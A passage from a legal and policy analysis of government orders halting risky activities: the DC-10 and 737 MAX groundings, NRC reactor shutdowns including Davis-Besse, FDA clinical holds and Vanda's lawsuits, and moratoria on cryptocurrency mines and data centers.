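The airlines came close to winning a month later. William Fowler, a judge at the NTSB, said he would lift the suspension in 48 hours unless the FAA successfully appealed to the full board. *Blow to DC10 hopes* (Bloxham, 1979) reported the ruling but mistakenly placed Fowler on the Supreme Court. The FAA's lawyer said the aircraft would stay grounded anyway, because a separate regulation barred any DC-10 from taking off or landing in the United States. The FAA lifted both the suspension and the regulation within days, making the appeal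 moot. But without the regulation, Fowler's ruling could have ended the grounding before the FAA finished its investigation.

Bond restored the certificate on July 13, after three investigation reports on the pylon, airline maintenance and the wing slats. The same day, the FAA issued directives on the weaknesses investigators had found. Before the next flight, airlines had to inspect the cables, pulleys and drive mechanisms that move the slats, and modify the stall-warning system to account for the slats on both wings. They had to repeat the slat inspections at least every 600 flight hours. Later that month, the FAA proposed requiring a second stall-warning device, for the co-pilot, within 1,500 flight hours. Fixing only the most urgent problems before flights resumed probably shortened the grounding.

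### Aircraft that other countries had certified

Suspending the US certificate did not ground DC-10s registered abroad, so Bond issued the separate regulation, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* (1979), on the evening of June 6. It took effect without notice or comment, and its stated justification was little more than a reference to "serious safety problems" and a finding that an emergency existed.

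Foreign governments at first grounded their own DC-10s too. European regulators and airlines then designed a special inspection and maintenance programme, which representatives of 14 nations reviewed in Zurich on June 18. Britain let its DC-10s fly again the next day, on condition that operators followed a detailed version of the programme, and other European countries did the same. The United States kept these aircraft out for more than three weeks. British Caledonian, Lufthansa, Swissair and the charter airline Balair sued.

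In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the airlines. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation, requires each country to recognize other members' airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet the treaty's minimum standards. An American statute also required the Administrator, Langhorne Bond, to act consistently with the country's treaties. Bond had never found that the European certificates fell below the minimum, so he could not disregard them.

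The government relied on Article 9, which lets a country temporarily close its airspace in an emergency. The court read that article as covering dangers on the ground that threaten all aircraft, not doubts about one model. The government's better argument was that the foreign certificates depended on the American approval of the DC-10's design, which Bond had suspended. The judges did not decide whether such dependence could ever justify a ban. They found no proof that the Europeans had relied on the American certificate alone, and Britain had required extra evidence, including on metal fatigue.

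The court accepted that accusing a foreign government of lax standards would be diplomatically awkward, but wrote that if the FAA wanted to rely on that accusation, "it must grasp that nettle". Bond had broad emergency powers over American aircraft, but they did not excuse him from complying with a treaty. One of the lawyers on the government's losing brief was Royce Lamberth, who decades later, as a judge, blocked three of the offshore wind orders.

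The court ruled about two years after the FAA lifted the ban, and the government argued that the case was moot. The court disagreed because the ban had ended too soon for courts to review it fully and the FAA still claimed the power to impose another. The Fifth Circuit took a narrower approach in 2010, dismissing the government's appeal over the drilling moratorium as moot. The foreign airlines had a stronger argument against mootness because they had challenged the regulation itself and still hoped to recover money.

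### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Faulty data from a sensor could cause the aircraft's automated flight control system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA then issued an emergency directive warning of the problem, with instructions for pilots. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed, killing 157 people.

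The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the second crash. Dozens of countries, including Canada and the members of the European Union, had already acted, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). Reints (2019) reported in *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* that the agency had publicly defended the aircraft until President Donald Trump announced the grounding on March 13. Boeing recommended a temporary suspension the same day. Business Jet Traveler quoted the company as saying it had "full confidence" in the aircraft and was acting "out of an abundance of caution".

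Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell signed the order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which took up about two pages of the Federal Register. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. Operators could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their certificates.

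Elwell's main finding was only that new evidence from the wreckage, combined with refined satellite data, showed "some similarities" between the crashes that required further investigation of a possible shared cause. But this was enough to explain why the FAA had changed its mind that day, whereas the Interior Department's public orders to the wind farms failed to explain its own change of mind. Elwell did not mention that the milder measure, the 2018 directive, had not prevented a second crash, although this was probably his best answer to anyone who asked why the FAA had to stop every flight.

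At first the order set no technical condition for lifting it, because nobody yet knew what repair would be enough. It was to last until the Administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it. Twenty months later, in November 2020, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) replaced the grounding of existing US aircraft with a directive on repairs. Operators had to install new flight control software, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight before carrying passengers. They also had to complete new pilot training and maintenance work.

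Neither Boeing nor any major US airline is known to have challenged the order in court. Victims' families sued Boeing, as did the Southwest Airlines pilots' union, whose members had lost pay when their flights were cancelled. The passenger group Flyers Rights sued the FAA for documents on Boeing's repairs and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2023.

Like the 1979 regulation, Elwell's order covered foreign airlines flying to the United States. *British Caledonian* might have given those airlines a claim if their own regulators had still considered the aircraft safe. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reported that at least 42 countries and the European regulator had also grounded the aircraft. Few foreign airlines therefore had reason to object.

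In January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same type of panel. It approved an inspection method later that month, and airlines began returning the aircraft to service after about three weeks. The FAA's task was simpler than in 2019, and it could act more precisely, because it knew which part had failed and which aircraft had that type of part.

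### Reactors that broke no pipe and ones whose operators slept

In March 1979 the NRC also ordered five reactors in Maine, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia to shut down within 48 hours because they shared an engineering fault. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a computer program that could understate the stress an earthquake would put on safety-related pipes.

The companies' licences depended on pipes that could withstand a strong earthquake, and because the calculations were faulty, nobody could be sure that the pipes would. No pipe had broken, and the companies could fairly object that a strong earthquake in the next few months was very unlikely and that replacement electricity was expensive. Each plant restarted after its owner had redone the analysis and made any necessary repairs.

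Two weeks after that order, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unit 1, next door, was undamaged and already shut for refuelling. The NRC ordered it to stay shut and required a hearing before it could restart. The owner had to make technical changes and show that its management was competent. The hearings took years, and the NRC reopened them after learning that operators had cheated on licensing exams.

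Local opponents went to court to keep Unit 1 closed. They argued that the NRC had to assess how a restart would affect residents' psychological health, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In May 1985 the commissioners voted to allow a restart, and the reactor started up that October after opponents lost their last requests for a delay.

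In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. It also blamed the managers, and required a plan to correct the whole operation before the plant could restart. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, replaced senior managers and retrained staff. The first of the two reactors restarted about two years later.

| Halt order | Regulator's concern | What had to happen before restart | Time stopped |
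|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Design might not meet certification standards | FAA finding that it did; slat inspections and changes to the stall warning | 37 days |
| Five reactors, 1979 | Faulty calculation of earthquake stress | New analysis and any necessary repairs | Months, depending on the plant |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 | Weaknesses exposed by the accident at Unit 2 | Technical changes, hearings on management and a vote by the commissioners | Over six years |
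| Peach Bottom, 1987 | Operators asleep on duty | New management, retraining and NRC approval | About two years |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Possible shared cause of two crashes | New software, wiring, tests and pilot training | 20 months |
| 737-9, 2024 | Panel blew out in flight | Inspection by an approved method | About three weeks |

The shortest halts ended with an inspection or repair that a mechanic could complete and an official could check. Managers' competence is much harder to measure, and at Three Mile Island each new sign of poor management gave the NRC a reason to keep investigating. A difficult technical repair can also take a long time, as it did for the 737 MAX, but the operator knows when it is finished.

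### Why these orders stood

Courts fully reviewed few of these orders, so their survival doesn't prove they were all lawful. A firm that needs its regulator's approval to restart has good reasons not to sue the regulator. But the orders had legal strengths that the drilling and wind orders lacked.

The most important difference is whether uncertainty counts against the regulator or the licence holder. Gaps in the evidence hurt the Interior Department's case in 2010, but Bond could treat doubt as a reason to act. A manufacturer holds a type certificate because it has shown that its design meets published standards. If new evidence undermines that showing, the regulator has grounds to suspend the certificate until the manufacturer shows again that the design complies. The NRC could make the same argument about the pipes.

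The regulators could also explain why they stopped every member of a group. The DC-10s shared a pylon design, the five reactors relied on the same computer program, and the 737-9s had the same panel. Interior had not shown any such link among the drilling rigs. For the DC-10 and the 737 MAX, the FAA could point to milder measures that had failed.

The regulator stopped the activity that caused the danger, such as flying a DC-10 with a cracked pylon. The government could not show that link for the half-built wind farms.

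Court procedure also helped the regulators. Firms normally challenge these orders directly in an appeals court, where three judges work from the agency's record and accept its factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The judges can suspend an order, but the court in *British Caledonian* observed that courts usually refuse emergency relief. Hornbeck and the wind developers could instead ask a single trial judge for a preliminary injunction within days or weeks. Emergency clauses in US aviation and nuclear law also let agencies act without a prior hearing. German officials who shut down reactors in 2011 without one lost in court partly for that reason.

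### Davis-Besse: the order that the NRC did not issue

In August 2001 the NRC asked, but did not order, the owners of certain reactors to check for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. It asked them to shut down and inspect by December 31, or explain why their plants were safe without an inspection. Brian Sheron, an NRC official, later insisted that the date had never been a regulatory requirement, in an interview for the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002).

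By late autumn, only the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and one other had not done the inspections. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the agency's five safety principles and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. After FirstEnergy resisted, the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of February 16, 2002, and the NRC never issued the order.

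In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's six-inch-thick lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explained that the reactor core would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed.

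Ordering the plant to shut down on December 31 would not have prevented the damage, because the acid had been eating into the lid for years, but it would have ended the danger about seven weeks earlier. The staff were worried about cracked tubes and did not know about the hole. Even so, those seven weeks exposed people nearby to a serious risk for little public benefit, and the plant avoided an accident partly by luck.

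The draft order would probably have survived a challenge. NRC staff had evidence of a potentially hazardous condition, because inspectors had found cracks at every similar US plant, according to NIRS. The regulation requires only adequate evidence, and FirstEnergy could not disprove the danger without the inspection it was trying to postpone. The company would also have had to answer under oath, though that might not have helped much. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's safety, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

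The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial harm to FirstEnergy. The GAO investigators also criticized how the staff had weighed the risk. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on licence changes instead. It did not always follow that guidance, and it did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year. Its estimate of the risk was too low, yet still exceeded the level that the agency normally accepted.

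Davis-Besse stayed shut until March 2004. By then the NRC had replaced its request with a binding order to inspect reactor lids, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But it rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and in its reply NRC (2004) complained that GAO had not given a balanced account. In 2001, written guidance would have forced the staff to explain why a plant that failed four of five safety principles could keep running, although rigid criteria could cause trouble if a new danger did not fit them.

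## FDA clinical holds, and why firms seldom challenge a regulator's hold

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops drug trials hundreds of times a year, far more often than aviation regulators ground fleets or nuclear regulators close reactors. Drug companies almost never sue over these orders. Vanda Pharmaceuticals did, and lost in 2020 after nearly a year in court. Most companies have good reasons to comply even when they think the FDA is wrong.

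### How a clinical hold works

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The application describes the drug, the laboratory and animal tests so far, and the proposed trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may then begin without formal approval.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(i)(3), it can do so at any time if a trial poses an unreasonable risk to participants, or for other reasons that it sets by regulation. The main grounds in the regulation, 21 C.F.R. 312.42, are that:

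- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running the trial are not qualified;
- the brochure that informs those doctors about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.

In later trials, which test whether a drug works, the FDA can also impose a hold if the design clearly cannot meet the trial's aims. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide for companies, lists missing safety data and doubts about product quality among the common triggers.

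The FDA has the most discretion when it bases a hold on missing information, because it does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. The company has to resolve the doubt, as with the DC-10's certificate.

A full hold stops all the trials under an application, while a partial hold restricts only some of the work, such as high doses or long treatment. When a hold stops an ongoing trial, the company cannot enrol anyone new and must normally take current participants off the drug. As NIH notes, the FDA may let participants stay on it if the likely benefit outweighs the risk.

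Unless participants face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a clinical hold. If that fails, the director of the division reviewing the drug can impose the hold by telephone with a brief explanation. The company must receive written reasons within 30 days of the call. It then prepares a complete response addressing every problem in the hold order. Within 30 days of receiving that response, the FDA must reply in writing, either lifting the hold or explaining why it will stay. Congress required the 30-day reply in a 1997 law, and the FDA added it to the regulation the following year. The trial cannot restart just because the FDA misses this deadline.

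A company that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA division to reconsider and then appeal to more senior officials, but unlike a reactor's owner, it cannot demand a hearing. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, its explanation of the 1987 rules, FDA acknowledged objections to both the proposed grounds for a hold and the procedures.

### How often the FDA uses holds

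FDA staff examined all 1,410 initial applications that the agency's drug center received in fiscal year 2013. The center placed 125, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing and quality problems were the most common reason, followed by problems with the trial itself and then animal toxicology. The rates and reasons were similar for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers. More than half of the applications on hold became active within a year. According to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, the agency wanted this information partly because rare-disease groups worried that drug development was too slow.

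Holds on cancer drugs were about as common. *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) cites an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose developers applied between 2014 and 2017. The agency put 75 of them, or 7.8%, on hold. Two-thirds of those were put on hold before the first human trial began.

The same article cites a *Wall Street Journal* count, based on a freedom-of-information request, that gives much larger totals. The FDA imposed an average of 557 holds a year from 2011 to 2016, 664 a year from 2017 to 2021, and 747 in 2022. The *Journal* presumably included holds on trials already under way and holds by the FDA's other centers, both of which the 2013 study left out. It also found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose by 43%, so holds per application rose by only about 16%.

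Holds on ongoing trials often follow a discovery more alarming than a manufacturing problem. In 2017 the FDA stopped all or part of three trials of Merck's cancer drug Keytruda in multiple myeloma because more patients were dying in the groups that received it. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) lists these holds alongside one the FDA placed on Sanofi's drug fedratinib in 2013. Sanofi sold the drug to Impact Biomedicines, which persuaded the FDA to lift the hold four years after it began.

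Outsiders learn about particular holds mainly from the companies, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* points out. The well-known examples therefore probably overrepresent companies with shareholders to inform, and perhaps long disputes.

### Vanda's lawsuit

Tradipitant is an experimental drug that Vanda licensed from Eli Lilly. In 2016 Vanda applied to test it for four weeks on people with gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. Vanda had already tested the drug on rats for six months and on dogs for three. The FDA let the four-week trial proceed.

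In April 2018 Vanda asked to extend treatment by 12 months. The FDA refused because Vanda had not done a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent animal, which in practice meant dogs, but it accepted a shorter extension that brought the total to three months. Vanda proposed a 12-month extension twice more, and on December 19 the FDA imposed a partial hold on treatment longer than three months.

The FDA's hold letter to Vanda Pharmaceuticals was badly drafted. The agency wrote that nine-month studies "are required" under an international guidance document that it had adopted only as a recommendation. The letter cited the correct regulation and one scientific paper, but barely explained what worried the agency about the drug, tradipitant. Vanda's *Open Letter* argued that the FDA had no specific concern about tradipitant and was treating the guidance as law.

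Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued on February 5, 2019. Its *Complaint to Set Aside Agency Action and for Declaratory Relief* (2019) asked the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., to overturn the hold. Just over a week later, the FDA asked the court to send the decision back to the agency so that it could explain the hold properly. Judge John Bates agreed in March, to let the agency "cure its mistakes". The FDA kept the hold and explained it at length. The three-month dog studies had already shown signs of toxicity, and the agency wanted to know whether these grew worse with longer treatment. It also explained why it considered nine months the scientific minimum.

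Judge Bates ruled for the FDA on January 31, 2020, in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (published on FindLaw). Vanda's most promising argument relied on the rule that an agency can't defend a decision with reasons it comes up with afterward. But an agency may expand on reasons it already had, and a memorandum and meeting slides from December 2018 had already discussed the dog results. The Interior Department had expanded on its reasons for the drilling moratorium in much the same way, but only after a judge blocked the moratorium, whereas the FDA's hold stayed in force throughout.

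Vanda also complained that the FDA had added studies supporting its own position without considering those Vanda cited in the lawsuit. Bates replied that the law gave the company no right to submit more evidence during the reconsideration. Vanda could instead have used the internal appeal, or asked the FDA in writing to lift the hold, attached its studies and received an answer within 30 days. Vanda understandably considered this pointless, because the FDA had already refused the 12-month extension three times. But the written request would have taken little effort and put the studies on the administrative record.

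Bates deferred almost completely to the FDA on the science. He relied on *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science in its own field. Vanda argued that the FDA had not shown that results in dogs predict harm to people. Bates answered that Congress had assumed a connection when it required animal tests, so the company was objecting to the statute. Vanda also pointed to a 2005 memorandum in which an FDA official saw no significant adverse effects in one tradipitant study. But the same official had thought the study inadequate to establish the drug's toxicity, and an agency may in any case overrule its staff.

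Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, a post on a blog for food and drug lawyers, called the FDA's win over Vanda "essentially guaranteed". She and her colleagues had predicted in February 2019 that the court would send the case back to the FDA, which would then explain itself better and win. Vanda could have dosed dogs for nine months in roughly the time the lawsuit took. But the company objected to the study on principle because it thought the dogs would die needlessly.

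### What happened to Vanda's holds

The 2018 hold still affected Vanda after the lawsuit. The FDA refused to approve tradipitant for gastroparesis, partly because it wanted longer-term safety data, according to BioSpace's *After Letter to Commissioner, FDA Finally Gives Vanda Reason for Rejection*. The hold had prevented Vanda from collecting such data unless it first did the dog study.

A separate partial hold limited a trial of tradipitant for motion sickness to 90 doses, and Vanda challenged it in a federal court in Florida. In October 2025, Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2025) announced that it would drop the lawsuit and that the FDA would review the hold again by November 26. The FDA lifted the hold on December 4. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025), officials now agreed that motion sickness is a short-lived reaction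 rather than a chronic condition, so Vanda did not need to do the six-month dog study that the FDA had wanted. At the end of the month, the FDA approved the drug for motion sickness under the name Nereus.

This outcome is separate from the 2020 case, in which Bates upheld a hold on gastroparesis trials. Vanda sued again in April 2026 over a partial hold on long-term gastroparesis research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vanda Sues FDA Over Suspended Drug Study for Stomach Disorder* (2026).

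Litigation may still have helped Vanda in 2025. The agreement followed the company's August appeals court win in a dispute over another drug (Fierce Pharma, *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*), and it covered several lawsuits. But few companies could copy this strategy. Karst (2024), in *Vanda-lay Litigation Industries, Inc*, counted 31 cases, including appeals, that Vanda had brought against the FDA or other government bodies in about five years. Many were requests for documents, and Vanda had other drugs on the market to help pay for the litigation.

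### Sarepta and the request to stop

A clinical hold covers research but does not stop a company from selling an approved drug. The FDA faced this limit in July 2025 with Elevidys, a gene therapy that Sarepta Therapeutics sells for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped supplying the drug for such patients. News then emerged that a man had died in a trial of a related Sarepta gene therapy for another muscle disease.

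On July 18 the FDA put the related trials on hold and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, because it saw no new danger to patients who could still walk. Three days later it agreed to a pause, saying it needed to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. On July 28 the FDA said Sarepta could resume shipments for patients who could walk.

The FDA could instead have tried to suspend the product's licence, but it would have had to state legal grounds that Sarepta could contest. Its request for a voluntary pause gave a judge almost nothing to review. The rules for drug trials similarly distinguish advice from orders. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), the FDA's advice to a company is "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with it.

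Such a request can protect patients within days, and the FDA can withdraw it just as quickly. However, it can leave the company without formal findings to answer or a condition for resuming. It also depends on the company believing that the regulator will go further. At Davis-Besse, the nuclear regulator did not go further.

### Comparing the delays

Most holds would probably end before a court could rule on them. Vanda waited almost 12 months for a judgment, and more than half of the initial applications that the FDA put on hold in 2013 became active within a year.

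Suppose a company needs three months to prepare a response to a hold and the FDA takes one month to reply. If each response has a 60% chance of success, the expected delay is 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7 months. Suppose instead that the company sues first, waits 12 months for a ruling and has a 20% chance of winning. A win would end the hold at once, but after a loss the company would have to start answering the FDA's questions, so the expected delay is 12 + (0.8 × 6.7), or about 17.3 months.

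More generally, if satisfying the FDA takes an expected *A* months, a lawsuit takes *T* months to reach judgment and the firm's chance of winning is *q*, then suing first takes an average of *T* + (1 − *q*)*A* months. That is faster than satisfying the FDA without suing only if *qA* is greater than *T*. The table applies this to three invented holds, again with a 12-month lawsuit and a 20% chance of winning.

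| What the FDA wants | Months lost by answering | Months lost by suing first | Chance of winning needed for suing to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing data | 6.7 | 17.3 | Not possible |
| A new nine-month animal study | 16 | 24.8 | Over 75% |
| Evidence that the company cannot easily produce | 40 | 44 | Over 30% |

These figures probably make suing look better than it is, because a court that finds the FDA's reasons inadequate may send the decision back for better ones. A company can also respond to the hold while suing. In the manufacturing example, only about 6% of holds would outlast three responses, so the lawsuit would usually become moot before judgment. Suing makes the most sense for a company that expects years of deadlock or, like Vanda, refuses to do what the FDA wants.

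Actual holds often last longer than the one in the manufacturing example. A large minority of the 2013 applications were still inactive after a year, although some of those sponsors may have lost interest in the drug. Court delay alone therefore cannot explain why so few companies sue.

A preliminary injunction would be much faster, and the offshore wind developers won theirs within six weeks. But a drug company would have to ask a judge to let people take a drug before a full hearing on whether it might injure them. Under *Winter*, that risk would weigh heavily against the company, even if it were losing a lot of money.

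### Other reasons not to sue

Judicial deference probably discourages lawsuits even more than delay does, because it lowers the chance of winning. *Loper Bright* does not help companies much, because it changed how judges read statutes, and a dispute over a hold is usually about whether the evidence shows that a drug is safe enough to test. Vanda's 2025 appeals court win does not help much either. The FDA had refused, without a hearing, to approve Vanda's sleep drug for jet lag. According to Mondaq's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard*, the court asked whether the FDA had shown that the company's expert evidence was "conclusively deficient". The law on holds gives companies no comparable right to a hearing, so a court would have no reason to apply such a demanding test.

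The requirement that an agency action be final does little to explain why firms seldom challenge formal holds. A hold has immediate legal consequences, and Judge Bates decided Vanda's case on the merits even though the company had skipped the internal appeal. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff suing under the APA need not use an optional internal appeal first. Finality is a much greater obstacle when the FDA merely asks a company to stop.

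A drug company also has to think about its next application. It may need the same division to lift the hold, agree to the design of a larger trial and approve the drug. Fear of retaliation is hard to measure, but a lawsuit can slow a company's other business with the FDA even if nobody holds a grudge. Fierce Biotech's *Vanda sues FDA over hearing delay as agency points to mass layoffs* reported that the FDA justified its slow timetable for a hearing partly by saying that the staff involved were also reviewing Vanda's motion sickness application and helping with its lawsuits. The FDA did approve that application, so dozens of lawsuits do not make approval impossible, although Vanda had settled some of them by then.

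There is less evidence that investors and customers punish a company for resisting. Sarepta's shares lost more than a third of their value on July 18, before the company publicly refused the FDA's request, so investors were probably reacting to the latest death and the threat to sales. Customers may matter more in other industries. Boeing, for example, could hardly have gained in 2019 by urging airlines to keep carrying passengers on the 737 MAX.

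Liability gives a company a strong reason to accept a regulator's request to stop a clinical trial. If the company continues and another patient dies, the family's lawyers can show the jury that the regulator had warned it. Liability explains less about why companies rarely challenge formal holds, because a company can obey the order while it sues, exposing no one to the drug. Liability becomes a concern again if the company wins and restarts the clinical trial.

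Even a firm that won in court might not be able to restart its trial. A trial also needs the approval of an ethics board, which can suspend it independently of the FDA, and doctors who are willing to enrol their patients. The drilling companies had a similar problem in 2010, when they won an injunction but nobody resumed drilling.

### Sound orders, or companies that cannot afford to object?

Many holds are probably justified. Manufacturing problems are the most common reason, and companies can often correct them. Lavoie, Fiorentino and colleagues, in *Investigational New Drugs Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed hold letters for cell and gene therapies and found similar deficiencies across applications. This suggests many companies overlook known requirements, although it could mean the FDA repeatedly asks for something of little value. FDA staff wrote the letters and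 helped write the study, so it is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right.

The FDA sometimes keeps a hold in place longer than necessary. It lifted the motion sickness hold without a new dog study, after accepting an argument about how to classify the condition. Fedratinib is a less clear example. The FDA approved it in 2019, but with a prominent warning about the kind of brain disorder that had led to the hold, so the original concern was reasonable even if four years was too long.

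Small companies are probably the least able to challenge a mistaken hold. A company with one drug and enough cash for 15 months cannot spend 12 of them waiting for a court to rule, so it will do the extra study, sell the drug to another company or close, and no court will decide whether the FDA was right.

The FDA could provide better evidence by publishing how often it lifts a hold after an internal appeal without receiving new data. A high rate would suggest that many holds were mistaken from the start. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because companies that think an appeal is hopeless may never file one.

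## Halting computation through land and power: cryptocurrency mines and data centers

Officials have used zoning, electricity service, and air permits to halt cryptocurrency mines since 2018 and data centers in 2026, mostly without regulating what the computers do. American law requires no permit to run a large computation, so officials can't stop one by withholding permission, as the FDA can with a drug trial. But a computing facility stands on land that a local government zones, usually draws electricity from a utility, and needs an air permit if it burns much fuel on site.

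### Cryptocurrency mines

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. This method, called proof of work, uses a lot of electricity, so miners look for places where power is cheap.

Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, had a fixed monthly allotment of cheap hydropower. In the winter of 2017–18 the city used more than its allotment, partly because of cryptocurrency mines, and had to buy the rest at market prices, which raised residents' bills. In March 2018 the city council banned new commercial mines for 18 months but let existing ones keep running. The state's utility regulator also allowed the city to charge the mines for the extra power they made it buy. This charge addressed the higher bills more directly than the ban did. The city lifted the ban early, in 2019, after writing new rules for mines.

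New York State used air permits instead. A November 2022 law barred the state for two years from issuing or renewing air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that generated electricity on site for proof-of-work cryptocurrency mines. The law did not affect mines that bought power from the grid, and it exempted plants that had already applied to renew their permits.

The exemption covered the best-known plant of this kind, which Greenidge Generation runs on Seneca Lake. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) had separately refused to renew Greenidge's permit in June 2022, because the plant's emissions conflicted with the state's climate law. Greenidge kept the plant running, since its old permit stayed in force while it contested the refusal. In November 2024 a state judge held that the DEC could refuse a permit on climate grounds but had not properly considered whether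 the plant was justified despite the conflict, so he sent the case back to the agency. The two sides settled a year later, more than three years after the refusal, and Greenidge got a new permit in return for a lower limit on its emissions.

In December 2022, British Columbia paused new grid connections for cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. To connect, a large customer must ask the utility to study whether its lines and power stations can carry the extra load, and then sign a connection agreement. Utilities normally have a duty to serve anyone who pays, so a government that wants to refuse one kind of customer has to lift that duty. The province did this by directing its utilities regulator to excuse the public utility, BC Hydro, from connecting new mines. This paused 21 projects with a combined requested load of about 1,400 megawatts. Mines already running could continue, and several close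 to connection could go ahead.

The forestry company Conifex, which had planned large mines, sued, arguing that the order discriminated against one class of customer. In February 2024 the province's Supreme Court, a trial court, upheld the order as reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The Court of Appeal dismissed Conifex's appeal in 2025. That October the government announced that it would make the ban on new mining connections permanent and ration power for new AI and other data centers through competitive bidding.

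Conifex had a weaker case than the landlords who defeated the CDC's eviction moratorium, because the province had express power to direct its utilities regulator. Electricity was also scarce, so each megawatt a mine used was unavailable to others. Officials can make the same scarcity argument about data centers without showing that the computing itself is harmful.

### Local data center moratoria in court

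In 2026 many counties and cities paused data center construction while they wrote rules on noise, water and power. In June, East Fishkill, a town in New York's Hudson Valley, adopted a three-year moratorium that blocked a proposed one-gigawatt facility, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). The facility could have been the largest in the state.

A county board has only the powers its state gives it. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) therefore advises developers to check whether state law lets the local body impose a moratorium and whether it followed the required procedure. Many courts hold, for instance, that a council cannot suspend a zoning ordinance by resolution alone. Developers can also ask whether the local body had evidence for its decision, though courts require evidence more often when it rules on one permit than when it sets general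 policy.

The table gives the outcome of seven disputes as of early December 2026.

| Place | Halt | Legal test or claim | Result | Ground or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | County moratorium until mid-2027 | Current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare | Judge struck it down in September | County had identified concerns but no such threat |
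| Chatham County, North Carolina | One-year county moratorium | State limits on local moratoria | Judge rejected it in September | Developer had spent $11 million on its plan |
| Nashville, Tennessee | City moratorium on permits | Whether the developer had a protected property interest | Judge dismissed most or all of the suit in October, without prejudice | Developer described its property interest inconsistently |
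| Hill County, Texas | One-year county moratorium | County's power under state law; taking; due process | County repealed it, and the suit ended | Developer had sought $100 million |
| Springfield, Missouri | City moratorium, likely to run through February 2027 | Irreparable harm | Judge refused an injunction in November | Developer had not shown such harm |
| Lowell, Massachusetts | City moratorium | No ruling on the merits | Parties agreed to dismiss the suit | No court judged the moratorium |
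| Logan County, Illinois | 12-month county moratorium | No court ruling | State's attorney declared it invalid | County went back to considering applications |

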